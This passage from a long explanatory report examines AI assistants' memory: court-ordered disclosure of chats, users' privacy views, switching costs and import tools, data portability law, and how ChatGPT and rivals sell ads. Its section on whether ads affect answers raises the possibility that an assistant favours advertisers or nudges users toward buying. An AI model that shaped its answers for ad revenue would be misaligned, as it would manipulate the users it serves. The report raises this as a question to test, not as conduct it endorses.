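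OpenAI fought the order as an overreach. An agreement with the news organizations, made public on October 9, 2025, ended its duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26. The company still had to preserve what it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving output from certain agreed accounts. In October, OpenAI said that it was storing the chats from April to September 2025 separately, that only a small legal and security team could open them, and that it was not handing them to the Times at that point.

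The plaintiffs have obtained other conversations. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld orders that OpenAI produce 20 million chats with identifying details removed, rejecting its objection that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI had drawn this sample at random from chats held between December 2022 and November 2024, so it did not come from the chats preserved under the 2025 order. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

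The scale of these demands reflects how much data OpenAI keeps. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the company retains tens of billions of conversation logs in the ordinary course of business. A court can order a company to hand over only the data it has, so the most reliable protection is for the company not to have it.

Lawyers in the copyright case are looking for copied articles, but in other cases they want one person's conversations. In December 2026 a US federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Few people will object to that disclosure, but other cases are less extreme. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations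 Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post report on a growing number of Americans whose private chats have become public in court, and notes that both police and opponents in civil lawsuits can seek them.

These disputes concern chats rather than stored memories. But a lawyer in a custody case would be able to search a one-page summary of a parent's health, work and relationships much faster than three years of conversations. The summary might also contain false inferences.

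### What users say they want

Many users do not know that assistants keep profiles of them. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students and graduates in their twenties. Some believed that an assistant remembers things only within one conversation, while others thought memory meant that the company was training its model on their chats. One participant who worked in AI research had never used the feature. Users who think memory ends with the conversation have no reason to look for a list of memories, so a settings page is unlikely to help them.

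The same participants liked what memory could do. They wanted to stop repeating themselves on long projects, and one looked forward to "a sense of closeness" with an assistant that knew them. Some already protected themselves by leaving out or disguising personal details. They asked for consent before an assistant stores something, the ability to edit and delete entries, limits on how companies use them, and a say over what the assistant infers about them as well as the facts it stores.

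Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 American ChatGPT users what a language model could infer about them from their own chats. The inferences came from the researchers' own software, not from OpenAI's records. Participants were more curious than upset, and their average comfort with the 215 inferences they rated was 4.0 out of 5. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Participants also judged 23 of the 166 accurate inferences not worth the system having.

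Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the information. Average comfort was 3.75 if the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act for the user. Participants felt they had made a bargain with the AI company but not with anyone else. The sample was small, young and at ease with AI, and people who distrust ChatGPT were unlikely to have had enough chats to take part. The averages therefore probably overstate how comfortable users in general are, though the gap between the AI company and the others is large enough to take seriously.

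Many participants also distinguished between what they had told ChatGPT about themselves and what they had typed only to complete a task. One had pasted in a job description, and ChatGPT treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and ChatGPT recorded that they were interested in acting. A third complained that ChatGPT had treated a single request as a habit: "I only asked you one time." ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake in the donated memories, where it recorded a user as having a new occupation that the user had apparently invented for a character.

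Participants wanted to correct false inferences, keep some true ones from outsiders, and have others expire when a task ended. Some current products already allow corrections and update old memories. But the main controls let users choose whether the assistant remembers something at all, while much of the participants' discomfort was about who else would use the information. One participant wanted OpenAI to ask permission every time it shared anything with a third party. Monteiro and colleagues are sympathetic, but they warn that approving every action could become unmanageable for users. They leave open how often an assistant should ask and how much it should decide by default.

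## Does memory make it harder to leave an assistant?

A user who dislikes how one assistant handles her information can move to another, but the new one will have no record of her. If the woman training for the half-marathon leaves ChatGPT for Gemini, she has to describe her knee, her race date and her physiotherapist's advice again. Until she does, Gemini's answers will suit her less well. Economists call this a switching cost, which is the money, time or quality a user loses by moving to a rival product.

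### How sellers profit from switching costs

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) surveys the economics of markets where customers lose something by leaving a seller. That potential loss gives the seller power over them. Suppose two assistants are equally good and switching costs a user $15. Her current provider can charge her up to $15 more in total than its rival does before she gains by leaving. Or it can charge the same price and give her up to $15 less in value, for example by lowering her usage limits.

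Rivals can foresee this profit, so they compete for new customers with introductory offers and price wars. A company that expects to earn an extra $15 from each user later can afford to spend nearly that much to attract her. In the simplest models, which have two periods, customers get a bargain in the first and overpay in the second. Farrell and Klemperer point out that this early competition can adequately replace ordinary competition, and can even be fiercer. Free service may therefore make up for what a user later overpays. But she can still get stuck with a worse product if a better one appears after she has settled in.

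Sellers don't necessarily overcharge customers in the second period either. *Bargains Followed by Bargains*, an article in the Journal of Economics & Management Strategy, examines sellers that must charge everyone the same price. A high price exploits existing customers but drives away new ones, and under some conditions switching costs make such markets more competitive. The need to attract new customers probably restrains subscription prices, since assistants generally advertise one price per plan. It does less to protect quality, which newcomers can't easily judge before they join.

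### A worked example

Suppose full memory is worth $6 a month to a user, so she would pay that much more for an assistant that knows her than for the same assistant without memory. A rival starts with no memory of her, builds it at a steady pace and catches up after five months. Her loss is $6 a month at the start and zero at the end, or $3 a month on average:

½ × $6 × 5 months = $15

Now suppose an import tool carries over 60% of the memory at once. The loss starts at 40% of $6, which is $2.40 a month. The rival builds a fifth of the full memory each month, so it needs two months for the rest:

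½ × $2.40 × 2 months = $2.40

The tool moves 60% of the memory but removes 84% of the cost, because the loss is smaller and ends sooner. Even incomplete imports can therefore make a big difference to competition. If a rival is worth $1 a month more in other respects, a user who looks a year ahead gains $12 by moving, which is enough to make her switch only if she has the tool.

The result depends heavily on how quickly the new assistant learns about her. If the missing 40% still took five months to replace, the loss would be $6 instead of $2.40. This could happen if the tool moved facts she would have mentioned in her first week anyway, such as her job and diet, and left behind details that rarely come up. But if a handful of facts provides most of the value, a new assistant will learn them quickly and even the original $15 is too high. The example also leaves out the time she spends switching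 and any old chats she can no longer search.

It also assumes that she stops using the old assistant. If both have free plans, she can keep asking the old one the questions that depend on memory while the new one learns about her, and may lose almost nothing. If the old subscription is $20 a month, keeping it for five months would cost her $100 to avoid a loss of $15.

Finally, the loss of an assistant's memory deters users from switching only if they expect it. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought memory ended with the conversation. A user who believes this would not hesitate to try a rival, but might find its answers generic and go back without knowing why.

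### What the import tools of 2026 move

In October 2025, the Social Science Research Council's *The Memory Walled Garden* described an assistant's memory as trapped in the application that collected it. Within six months, Anthropic and Google were both offering to import users' memory from other assistants.

On March 2, Anthropic gave free users memory and made it easier to import memories from other assistants. The user copies a prompt written by Anthropic into her old assistant, telling it to list every stored memory, with dates and in her own words where possible, without summarizing or omitting anything. She pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the important information and saves it as separate entries that she can review. Because the import feature is a prompt, as Willison observed, Anthropic doesn't need OpenAI's cooperation to import memories from ChatGPT, but Claude receives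 only what ChatGPT lists.

That list may be incomplete. When Jarin and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it remembered, it gave only 39% of the details it had kept. Anthropic's prompt is much more thorough than their question and may well retrieve more. But if an import carried only 39% of the memory's value, the loss in the example would fall to about $5.60, more than twice the loss with 60%.

Users can lose more information when they import their memories into a new assistant. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". But Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* calls imports experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Someone who mostly used ChatGPT to talk about her family could lose much of what she tried to transfer.

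Google released its tools for Gemini on March 26. In *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) acknowledges that starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you "can feel daunting". One of the tools works like Anthropic's. The other lets users upload their full chat history from another service, then search and continue those conversations in Gemini. Users can upload five files a day of up to 5 GB each, and an import can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini Tools To Import AI Memories and Chat History* reports that only text is transferred, not images, files or attachments. Google was still advertising the transfer of chat history in November, in *ICYMI* (2026).

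A full history can carry much more than a summary, including details that the old assistant never saved. Google also gains more than a new user, because it saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. Someone who had switched off training in ChatGPT could end up giving Google years of the same conversations to train on.

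*How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta also accepts chat files from other services. It criticizes these imports for making it hard to choose what to bring, so a user may have to move everything, including chats about a health scare or an argument with her sister, or move nothing. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, built a free tool called Selective Memory to address this. It reads a file exported from ChatGPT or Claude, flags conversations that may be sensitive, and lets the user remove or redact them before uploading the rest elsewhere. The tool runs on the user's device, which protects the chats, but users have to install the programming language Python and review conversations one by one, so it is closer to a demonstration than something most people would use.

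OpenAI's most complete import tool is for Codex, its coding agent. According to *Import to Codex*, it can transfer instructions, settings, projects and the last 30 days of chats from other agents, though users may have to sign in to connected services again. Moving personal memories into ChatGPT takes more work. A Taiwanese guide to moving in both directions, 蘇's *換AI不用重教一次！* (2026), lists two steps for going from ChatGPT to Claude and six for the reverse. Someone leaving Claude exports their chats, has Claude condense them into a file, uploads the file to ChatGPT and asks it to remember the useful parts. The first download contains only links to the chats, and Claude's mobile apps can't export them.

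### Why companies promote import over export

In the example, an import tool saves $12.60 for a person joining the company that built it, and an export tool saves the same amount for a person leaving. Only the import tool brings that company a customer. A company with few users has little to lose from making it easy to switch in both directions. The market leader has more to lose, because most of the people who might switch are already its customers.

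Farrell and Klemperer predict this pattern. They argue that incompatible products are often more profitable, especially for dominant companies with many existing customers, and that companies therefore probably choose incompatibility too often. OpenAI fits this description of a dominant company, since ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's effort on Codex also fits their argument, since Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* gives Claude's coding abilities as one reason to leave ChatGPT.

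Some companies make it easier to leave. ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their chats, and Anthropic explains how to take Claude's memories to a competitor. A company may do this because the law requires it, or because people are more willing to try a product they can easily leave. But users still have to transfer the downloaded data to the new assistant. ChatGPT's downloads also no longer seem to include memory entries, so users may have to copy those separately.

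A common file format would make it easier to switch assistants. The Data Transfer Initiative, an industry-backed nonprofit that promotes moving data between services, has written one for AI conversations, which it describes in *AI & Data Portability*. The technical work looks manageable, but Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, see the main difficulty as giving companies a commercial reason to make memory portable.

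### What European law lets users take

Article 20 of the GDPR entitles people to receive the personal data they have provided to a company and to pass it on to another. The data must come in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and people can have the first company send it directly to the second where this is technically feasible. The right applies to automated processing based on the person's consent or on a contract with them. DTI's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) reports that downloads have become common, while direct transfers remain rare.

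This right largely excludes inferences. In 2017 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data that a company observes, such as a search history, but not conclusions the company draws from it. The woman could take the chat in which she described her injury, but she could not use Article 20 to demand the entry "Prefers low-impact exercise and avoids hills", which ChatGPT had inferred. That entry was wrong, so she is better off without it, but she also could not demand a correct inference drawn from months of conversation. The exclusion matters less when the full chats move, because the new assistant can draw its own conclusions from them.

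The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Article 6(9) requires them to provide free and effective portability, including continuous, real-time access, for data that users provide or generate through their activity on the service. This wording is broader than the GDPR's, but it doesn't mention inferences, and companies could argue that a profile is their own work.

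The duty covers only designated services. The law allows the Commission to designate virtual assistants, and the Open Markets Institute and others used a recent review of the law to ask the Commission to include assistants and chatbots, according to DTI. Google Search is already designated, so Europeans can have their search history, one of Gemini's sources, sent to a competitor.

Neither right obliges the new company to accept the data. When Google introduced its tools for importing data into Gemini, it left out the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, the region where people have the strongest rights to take their data out of ChatGPT.

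### Do people stay because of memory?

Android Authority writes that people tend to stick with one chatbot to keep their memory and chat history, but gives no figures. Anthropic and Google evidently consider lost memory an obstacle to switching, since both built tools to address it. They know more than outsiders about why people hesitate to switch, but "don't start over" could also be good marketing even if hardly anyone cared about losing memory.

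The surge of new Claude users that Bloomberg reported in March 2026 began before Anthropic made importing easier, which suggests the barrier to switching is not very high for people with a strong reason to leave. DTI observed that people were choosing assistants based on their values, sometimes reacting suddenly to the news, and Engadget mentions anger at OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense. Many of the new users must have had months of history in ChatGPT. But Anthropic did not say how many gave up ChatGPT, and some may have added Claude as a second assistant.

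OpenAI's total of 1.2 billion weekly users doesn't show whether memory makes people less likely to leave, either. It includes anyone who uses Claude all day and ChatGPT once a week, and it doesn't show how many of last year's users still use ChatGPT. None of this evidence isolates memory's effect on retention.

OpenAI is in a good position to measure that effect. It released memory in stages, starting with a small test group, so some users didn't have the feature during the early stages. If OpenAI chose the first testers at random, it could tell whether memory increased retention by comparing the share of each group still using ChatGPT six months later.

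Even a large effect could have an innocent explanation. ChatGPT answers questions about a user's past much better than it did in 2024, and people may stay because the product now serves them better. The user in the example gets $6 of real value every month. A company that failed to provide that value would lose her, so her loyalty doesn't show that she is trapped. The same person can stay both because the product is better and because leaving is hard, and either reason produces the same retention figures.

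Making it easier to move helps distinguish switching costs from preference. If more of ChatGPT's long-standing users left once they could take their history to Gemini, the switching cost had been keeping some of them. If they stayed, that would suggest they preferred ChatGPT, provided they knew about the transfer tool and it worked well.

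## How do companies earn advertising revenue from what assistants know?

Ads are one way for a provider to recover the cost of serving people who use its assistant for years without paying. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the US on February 9, 2026, and had extended them to 89 countries by October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

An assistant can show contextual ads, which depend only on the current conversation, or personalized ads, which depend partly on stored information about the user. If the woman with the knee injury asks ChatGPT how to spend a weekend in Lisbon and sees an ad for a hotel, the ad is probably contextual. If she instead sees one for running shoes because she spent the autumn discussing a half-marathon, it is personalized.

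### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads may appear on the Free and Go plans but not on Plus, Pro or the business and education plans. They appear in a labeled box below an answer, and OpenAI is also testing ads while ChatGPT generates an image. Ads don't appear in temporary chats or on accounts that OpenAI believes belong to people under 18, and OpenAI keeps them away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics.

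Free users can switch ads off if they accept fewer messages a day and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers pay $8 a month in the US but don't have this option, according to *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), a survey by the founder of a privacy website. To avoid ads, they have to move up to Plus, or move down to Free and switch ads off there.

An advertiser supplies a headline, a description, an image and a link, and can add "context hints" describing the conversations or topics where its product may be relevant. OpenAI's system compares all this with what the user seems to want. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model interprets the user's intent over several messages. The earlier messages help because a question such as "which is quieter?" is hard to interpret without the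 context that the user has been comparing hotels.

If several ads fit, they compete in an auction. In early November 2026, OpenAI's guide for advertisers described it as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" and recommended starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click. A mid-November version of the guide leaves out this description, so OpenAI may have changed the method or just stopped describing it.

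In a plain second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only about the second-highest bid. When a platform weights bids by relevance, a high bid for an unsuitable ad can lose to a lower bid for a suitable one. OpenAI's guide gives no formula, but ad platforms commonly multiply the bid by the estimated chance of a click. The winner then pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score.

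Suppose a hotel bids $4 a click and a running shop bids $5 when the woman asks about Lisbon. The numbers below are invented.

| What the system knows | Hotel's score | Running shop's score | Winner and price per click | Revenue per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is asking about Lisbon | 1% × $4 = 4¢ | 0.4% × $5 = 2¢ | Hotel, $2.00 | $20 |
| She is also training for a race | 1% × $4 = 4¢ | 1.2% × $5 = 6¢ | Shop, $3.33 | $40 |
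| She is also staying with her sister | 0.1% × $4 = 0.4¢ | 1.2% × $5 = 6¢ | Shop, $0.33 | $4 |

More knowledge about a user doesn't automatically bring in more money, even when it produces a better ad. Knowing about the race doubles OpenAI's revenue because a second advertiser has a good reason to compete for her attention. Knowing about the sister cuts it by 90% because the hotel no longer competes seriously and the shop wins at a low price. In practice, other advertisers might replace the hotel, and a minimum price would limit the loss.

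When ad personalization and the "Past chats and memory" setting are both on, ChatGPT may use a user's saved memories, recent chats and reactions to earlier ads to select an ad. Users can see and delete the list of ads they have viewed and the topics OpenAI has noted for advertising. Clicking or hiding an ad doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory, but if a user asks about an ad through the "Ask ChatGPT" button, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation later.

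When a user turns off ad personalization, ChatGPT chooses ads using only the current conversation and basic details such as general location and language. If memory stays on, though, remembered details can still enter that conversation. For example, ChatGPT might mention the user's half-marathon in an answer about Lisbon. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" only among the signals for personalized ads, so the system should ignore that part of the answer for someone who has opted out, but users have no easy way to confirm that it does.

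### What OpenAI and advertisers tell each other

Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw an ad, how many clicked and how many then bought something. They do not receive chats, memories or names. If a user chooses to message an advertiser through an ad, however, the advertiser sees those messages.

Advertisers send more detailed information back to OpenAI. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced two tools that report what people do after they engage with an ad. One is a pixel, which is code on the advertiser's website. The other, the Conversions API, lets the advertiser's own computers send the data. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), OpenAI's US privacy policy of April 30 was the first to disclose that the company may receive information about users' purchases from advertisers. The policy's stated purpose for this is to measure and improve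 the effectiveness of ads.

*ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German analysis of OpenAI's European policy, reports that OpenAI uses purchase data, among other information, to show Free and Go users more relevant ads. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to users that its ads rely on information that "stays within ChatGPT".

The pixel can also collect information that a user would never type into a chat. Zoltan's website tested US telehealth sites and found that OpenAI's pixel sent OpenAI the full address of a page about erectile dysfunction. The test does not show whether OpenAI linked the visit to anyone's ChatGPT account or used it to choose an ad. Keeping ads away from conversations about health does not stop OpenAI from receiving health information this way. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) also mentions "custom audiences", a term that on other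 ad platforms usually means lists of existing customers that an advertiser uploads.

OpenAI also shares some data outside the company to advertise its own products on other sites. According to Zoltan, a spokesperson told the trade magazine Adweek that this can include cookie or device identifiers but not conversations. In its policy, OpenAI states that it doesn't "sell" personal data, and it puts the word in quotation marks because US state laws give it a specific meaning. The same laws treat sharing data for targeted advertising as a separate category, and users can opt out of such sharing in their account settings.

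In September 2026 OpenAI began testing ads that let users chat with a bot. After clicking an ad, a user can start a conversation with a "Sponsored Agent", which answers questions on behalf of a business (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Schwartz (2026) reports in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* that OpenAI labels these conversations, keeps them separate from the original chat and is testing them with selected US advertisers.

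From an ordinary ad, a hotel learns only that somebody clicked. If OpenAI's rule on messages to advertisers also covers these agents, a woman who tells the hotel's agent about her budget, her dates and the friend she is traveling with has given the hotel all that information. She may get a better room, but she has to remember that the chatbot represents the hotel, even though it appears in the same app as ChatGPT and responds in much the same way.

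### Do the ads affect ChatGPT's answers?

OpenAI says that advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's responses, that ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and that ChatGPT has no access to which ads a user has been shown unless the user shares one. This arrangement would rule out the simplest kind of influence, in which a model has information about who is paying and praises their product.

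Zoltan points out that nobody outside OpenAI can verify the claim, and recommends reading it as a promise. Outsiders can confirm that ads carry labels and appear below the answer. They can also test for large effects by asking the same shopping questions on accounts with and without ads and counting how often ChatGPT recommends advertisers' products. Another test is to compare answers in Britain and the US, since ads reached Britain six months later. But a difference between plans could come from different models or usage limits, and a change over time could come from a model update. Companies that spend heavily on ads also tend to be well known, so ChatGPT might recommend them anyway.

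Such tests look for favoritism toward particular advertisers, so they would miss a more general shift, such as the assistant suggesting purchases more often, which could create more opportunities for ads. OpenAI has said nothing to suggest that it wants this, but ruling out such a shift would require information about how the company trains its models and which results it rewards.

OpenAI reported in March, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. This is mildly reassuring about how people feel, but it doesn't show whether the answers changed, since users would be unlikely to notice a small bias.

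### What ChatGPT ads earn

OpenAI first sold ChatGPT ads to large brands, charging $60 per thousand views and requiring a commitment of at least $200,000, according to PPC Land. Within about nine weeks the price had fallen to as little as $25, and OpenAI later lowered the minimum to $50,000. In May it opened a self-service system for smaller businesses. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 in October.

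Companies usually report the growth of such a business as an annualized run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The run rate of ChatGPT ads passed $100 million in March and reached $1 billion by August 31. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that it rose from $2 billion before the holidays to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday is one of the busiest online shopping days of the year, so the $3 billion rate may not hold in January.

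OpenAI has earned much less than $3 billion from ads so far. If the run rate rose steadily between the reported dates and stayed at $3 billion through December, ads would bring in about $0.9 billion in 2026. That is well below OpenAI's goal of $2.5 billion for the year, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026).

Ads bring in a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion. Even the peak figure for ads, $3 billion, is 6% of that, so for now OpenAI depends far more on customers who pay it directly.

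Dividing $3 billion by ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users gives the revenue per person:

$3 billion ÷ 1.2 billion = $2.50 a year

At $25 per thousand views, $2.50 buys 100 ads a year, or about two a week. A single click costs more than $2.50 at the bids OpenAI recommends.

The figure understates what OpenAI earns from each person who can see ads, because the 1.2 billion include paying subscribers on ad-free plans, minors, people who have chosen the ad-free option, and people in countries where ads have not launched. If only half of them could see ads, OpenAI would earn $5 from each of those who could. But using the pre-holiday run rate would lower either result by a third.

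A ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the US, or $240 a year. One subscriber brings in as much revenue as showing ads to 96 average users, so OpenAI would gain more revenue by persuading one free user in 50 to subscribe than it now earns by showing ads to all 50. The difference in profit is smaller because subscribers use more computing, and many people will never pay $240 a year.

OpenAI expects ads to become much more important, and Axios reports that it aims for $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030. That would be about $83 a year for each of today's weekly users, not far below the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays. The company could approach that goal by adding users, showing more ads or raising ad prices. The goal also gives it a strong reason to make more use of what it knows about people.

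### How other companies use chats for ads

Meta earns money from its assistant without putting ads in the chat. In October 2025, it announced that from December 16 it would use what people say to Meta AI to choose posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may see posts about trails, suggestions for hiking groups and ads for boots. Zoltan found that this covers typed and spoken chats and that users cannot switch it off, though they can exclude WhatsApp by not linking it to their other Meta accounts.

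Meta does not use conversations to target ads if they are about topics such as religion, health, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. These exclusions depend on recognizing the topic. A request for kosher recipes is about cooking, but it also gives information about the person's religion. The policy of using conversations for ad targeting exempted the EU, the UK and South Korea when it began, and still did in December 2026.

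By the middle of that year, Jarin and colleagues had found that Meta AI no longer remembered users between conversations. Chats could still influence the ads on Facebook and Instagram, so a company can keep profiling users for advertising after it removes the memory that helped them.

Google shows ads in its AI answers in Search, including AI Mode, a version of Search that works like a chatbot. Its Gemini app had no ads in early December 2026, but Google had posted a job for someone to add them. By default, Google does not use Gemini chats for ads, and Zoltan advises users who want to keep it that way not to connect those chats to AI Mode.

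Google had long promised not to use the contents of Gmail, Drive and Photos for advertising, but on October 16, 2026, it introduced an exception. Personal Intelligence now lets Gemini read many of the same emails and photos to answer questions, so any link between that material and ads matters more than it did when Gmail was just a mailbox.

Microsoft's approach is the closest to OpenAI's. The table shows what Zoltan found for the remaining products on December 6, 2026.

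| Product | Where ads appear | What can influence them | What users can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | In chats, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | The current chat and, with personalization on, past chats, memories and other Microsoft data | Turn personalization off |
| Google's AI answers in Search | Within answers, in English, in 12 countries outside the EU | The search and, with personalization on, the user's Google ad profile | Turn personalization off |
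| Amazon's shopping assistant and Alexa+ | Sponsored products and suggested questions in shopping chats, and conversational ads on Alexa+ | The user's activity on Amazon | Change advertising and privacy settings |
| xAI's Grok | No launch found, though xAI promised advertisers paid placement in August 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Perplexity | None since it phased out ads in late 2025 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

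Unlike the others, Amazon also runs the shop, so when someone buys through its assistant, it can earn money from the sale as well as the ad. It also already knows what the customer has bought. Perplexity's withdrawal from advertising and Anthropic's pledge in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads show that a company can run an assistant without ads, at least while other customers or investors pay for it.

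### Where users get personalized ads

Zoltan reports that personalized ads are on by default wherever OpenAI offers them, so US users who don't want them have to find the setting and turn them off. Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT ads are being rolled out to 31 European countries*, describes OpenAI's August expansion of ads to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and Switzerland. OpenAI states that personalized ads are "not initially available" there. Ads in those countries depend on the current conversation and a few details such as location.

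It is less clear whether OpenAI personalizes ads in the UK. Ads launched there by August 11, and OpenAI doesn't list the UK among the places without personalization. That suggests it can offer personalized ads to British users, but OpenAI says only that their availability depends on the country and the user's settings. ChatGPT shows ads in both the UK and South Korea, where Meta doesn't use AI chats for ads.

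OpenAI has prepared for personalized ads in the EU. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's European privacy policy allows it to use past chats for ads if the user consents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, describes a prompt that will ask European users to opt in before personalized ads begin. Americans have to opt out if they don't want them.

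In both places, refusing personalization doesn't remove the ads. A European who declines still gets ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and device type. OpenAI relies on a legal ground other than consent for these ads. Someone in Dublin or Denver who asks which mattress to buy will probably see a mattress ad, whatever their settings.

### How much do stored profiles add?

Estimates of how much user tracking adds to ad revenue on ordinary websites vary widely. *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues* (Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti, 2019) examined millions of ad sales by one large media company and found that it earned only about 4% more from an ad when a cookie identifying the user was available. *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (Johnson, Shriver and Du, 2020) found that ads shown to Americans who had opted out of behavioral targeting brought in 52% less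 than comparable ads shown to other users. The two studies examined different sellers and compared users in different ways, so the effect probably depends a good deal on the setting.

*Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (Goldfarb and Tucker, 2011) used surveys of 3.3 million people to measure how European privacy rules affected banner ads. The ads became about 65% less effective, on average, at increasing people's intention to buy, with larger losses on general sites such as news pages. Advertisers on a travel site can more easily do without profiles because the site's subject already indicates what its readers may want to buy.

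A conversation with an assistant often reveals even more about what someone wants than a visit to a travel site does. OpenAI tells advertisers that people explain their goals, priorities and constraints. If a user has just described a bad back, a small bedroom and a budget of $800, a record of earlier chats may do little to improve the choice of mattress ad. OpenAI has launched ads that don't use profiles across Europe, so it evidently thinks they are worth selling.

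Stored information should be more useful for choosing ads when the current conversation has nothing to do with shopping. Someone who asks for a rhyme for a birthday poem reveals little about what they might buy. If ChatGPT has stored that the person is renovating a kitchen, it can show an ad for tiles.

Nobody outside the companies can yet say how large either effect is. OpenAI's announcements give totals for the whole ad business without separating personalized from contextual ads. Comparing US and European revenue wouldn't isolate the effects, because Americans and Europeans also differ in what they buy and in what advertisers will pay to reach them. OpenAI could find out by showing a random group of users ads that ignore stored information, then comparing revenue from that group with revenue from other users.

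Advertisers are uncertain too. During the early tests, one person quoted by Digiday said they did not know what a ChatGPT user was worth. OpenAI cites an online shop whose sales from ChatGPT ads were three times what it spent on them, but OpenAI chose the example, and some of those customers might have bought from the shop anyway. OpenAI has also signed deals with two ad technology companies, Magnite and PubMatic, to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. If much of the space is still unsold, finding more advertisers may currently matter more to OpenAI's revenue than knowing more about each user.

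That could change as the market fills up. If profiles add little advertising value to a chat about mattresses but a lot to one about a poem, the extra revenue from memory would come mainly from showing ads to people who weren't thinking of buying anything.

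## When does profit diverge from users' reflective interests?

Someone renovating a kitchen may be glad to see an ad for tiles, even while looking for a rhyme. Extra revenue from a profile therefore doesn't prove harm, and neither does a long conversation. Economists and computer scientists have tried to identify when a company earns more by giving people something they would not choose on reflection. Two of their models are particularly useful here, but one concerns social media feeds and the other online platforms that sell products, so applying them to assistants takes care.

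### More use, less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips or may be hoping the host will take them away. A host who considers only what guests eat will refill the bowl in both cases.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next with probability *p*, which they call the content's moreishness. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. Its interest survives each item with probability *q*, so on average it wants 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items. Each of these is worth *v*, and every item costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have done with the time.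 Once the deliberate self has had enough, further items are worth nothing, but the user stays until the impulsive self loses interest. This gives two averages:

Items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, the deliberate self avoids the product altogether.

An assistant's reply can take the place of a post. Suppose the woman who is up at midnight worrying about a job offer wants five replies (*q* = 0.8), each worth 2 to her, and each reply takes time that is worth 1 to her.

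| Moreishness (*p*) | Replies read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
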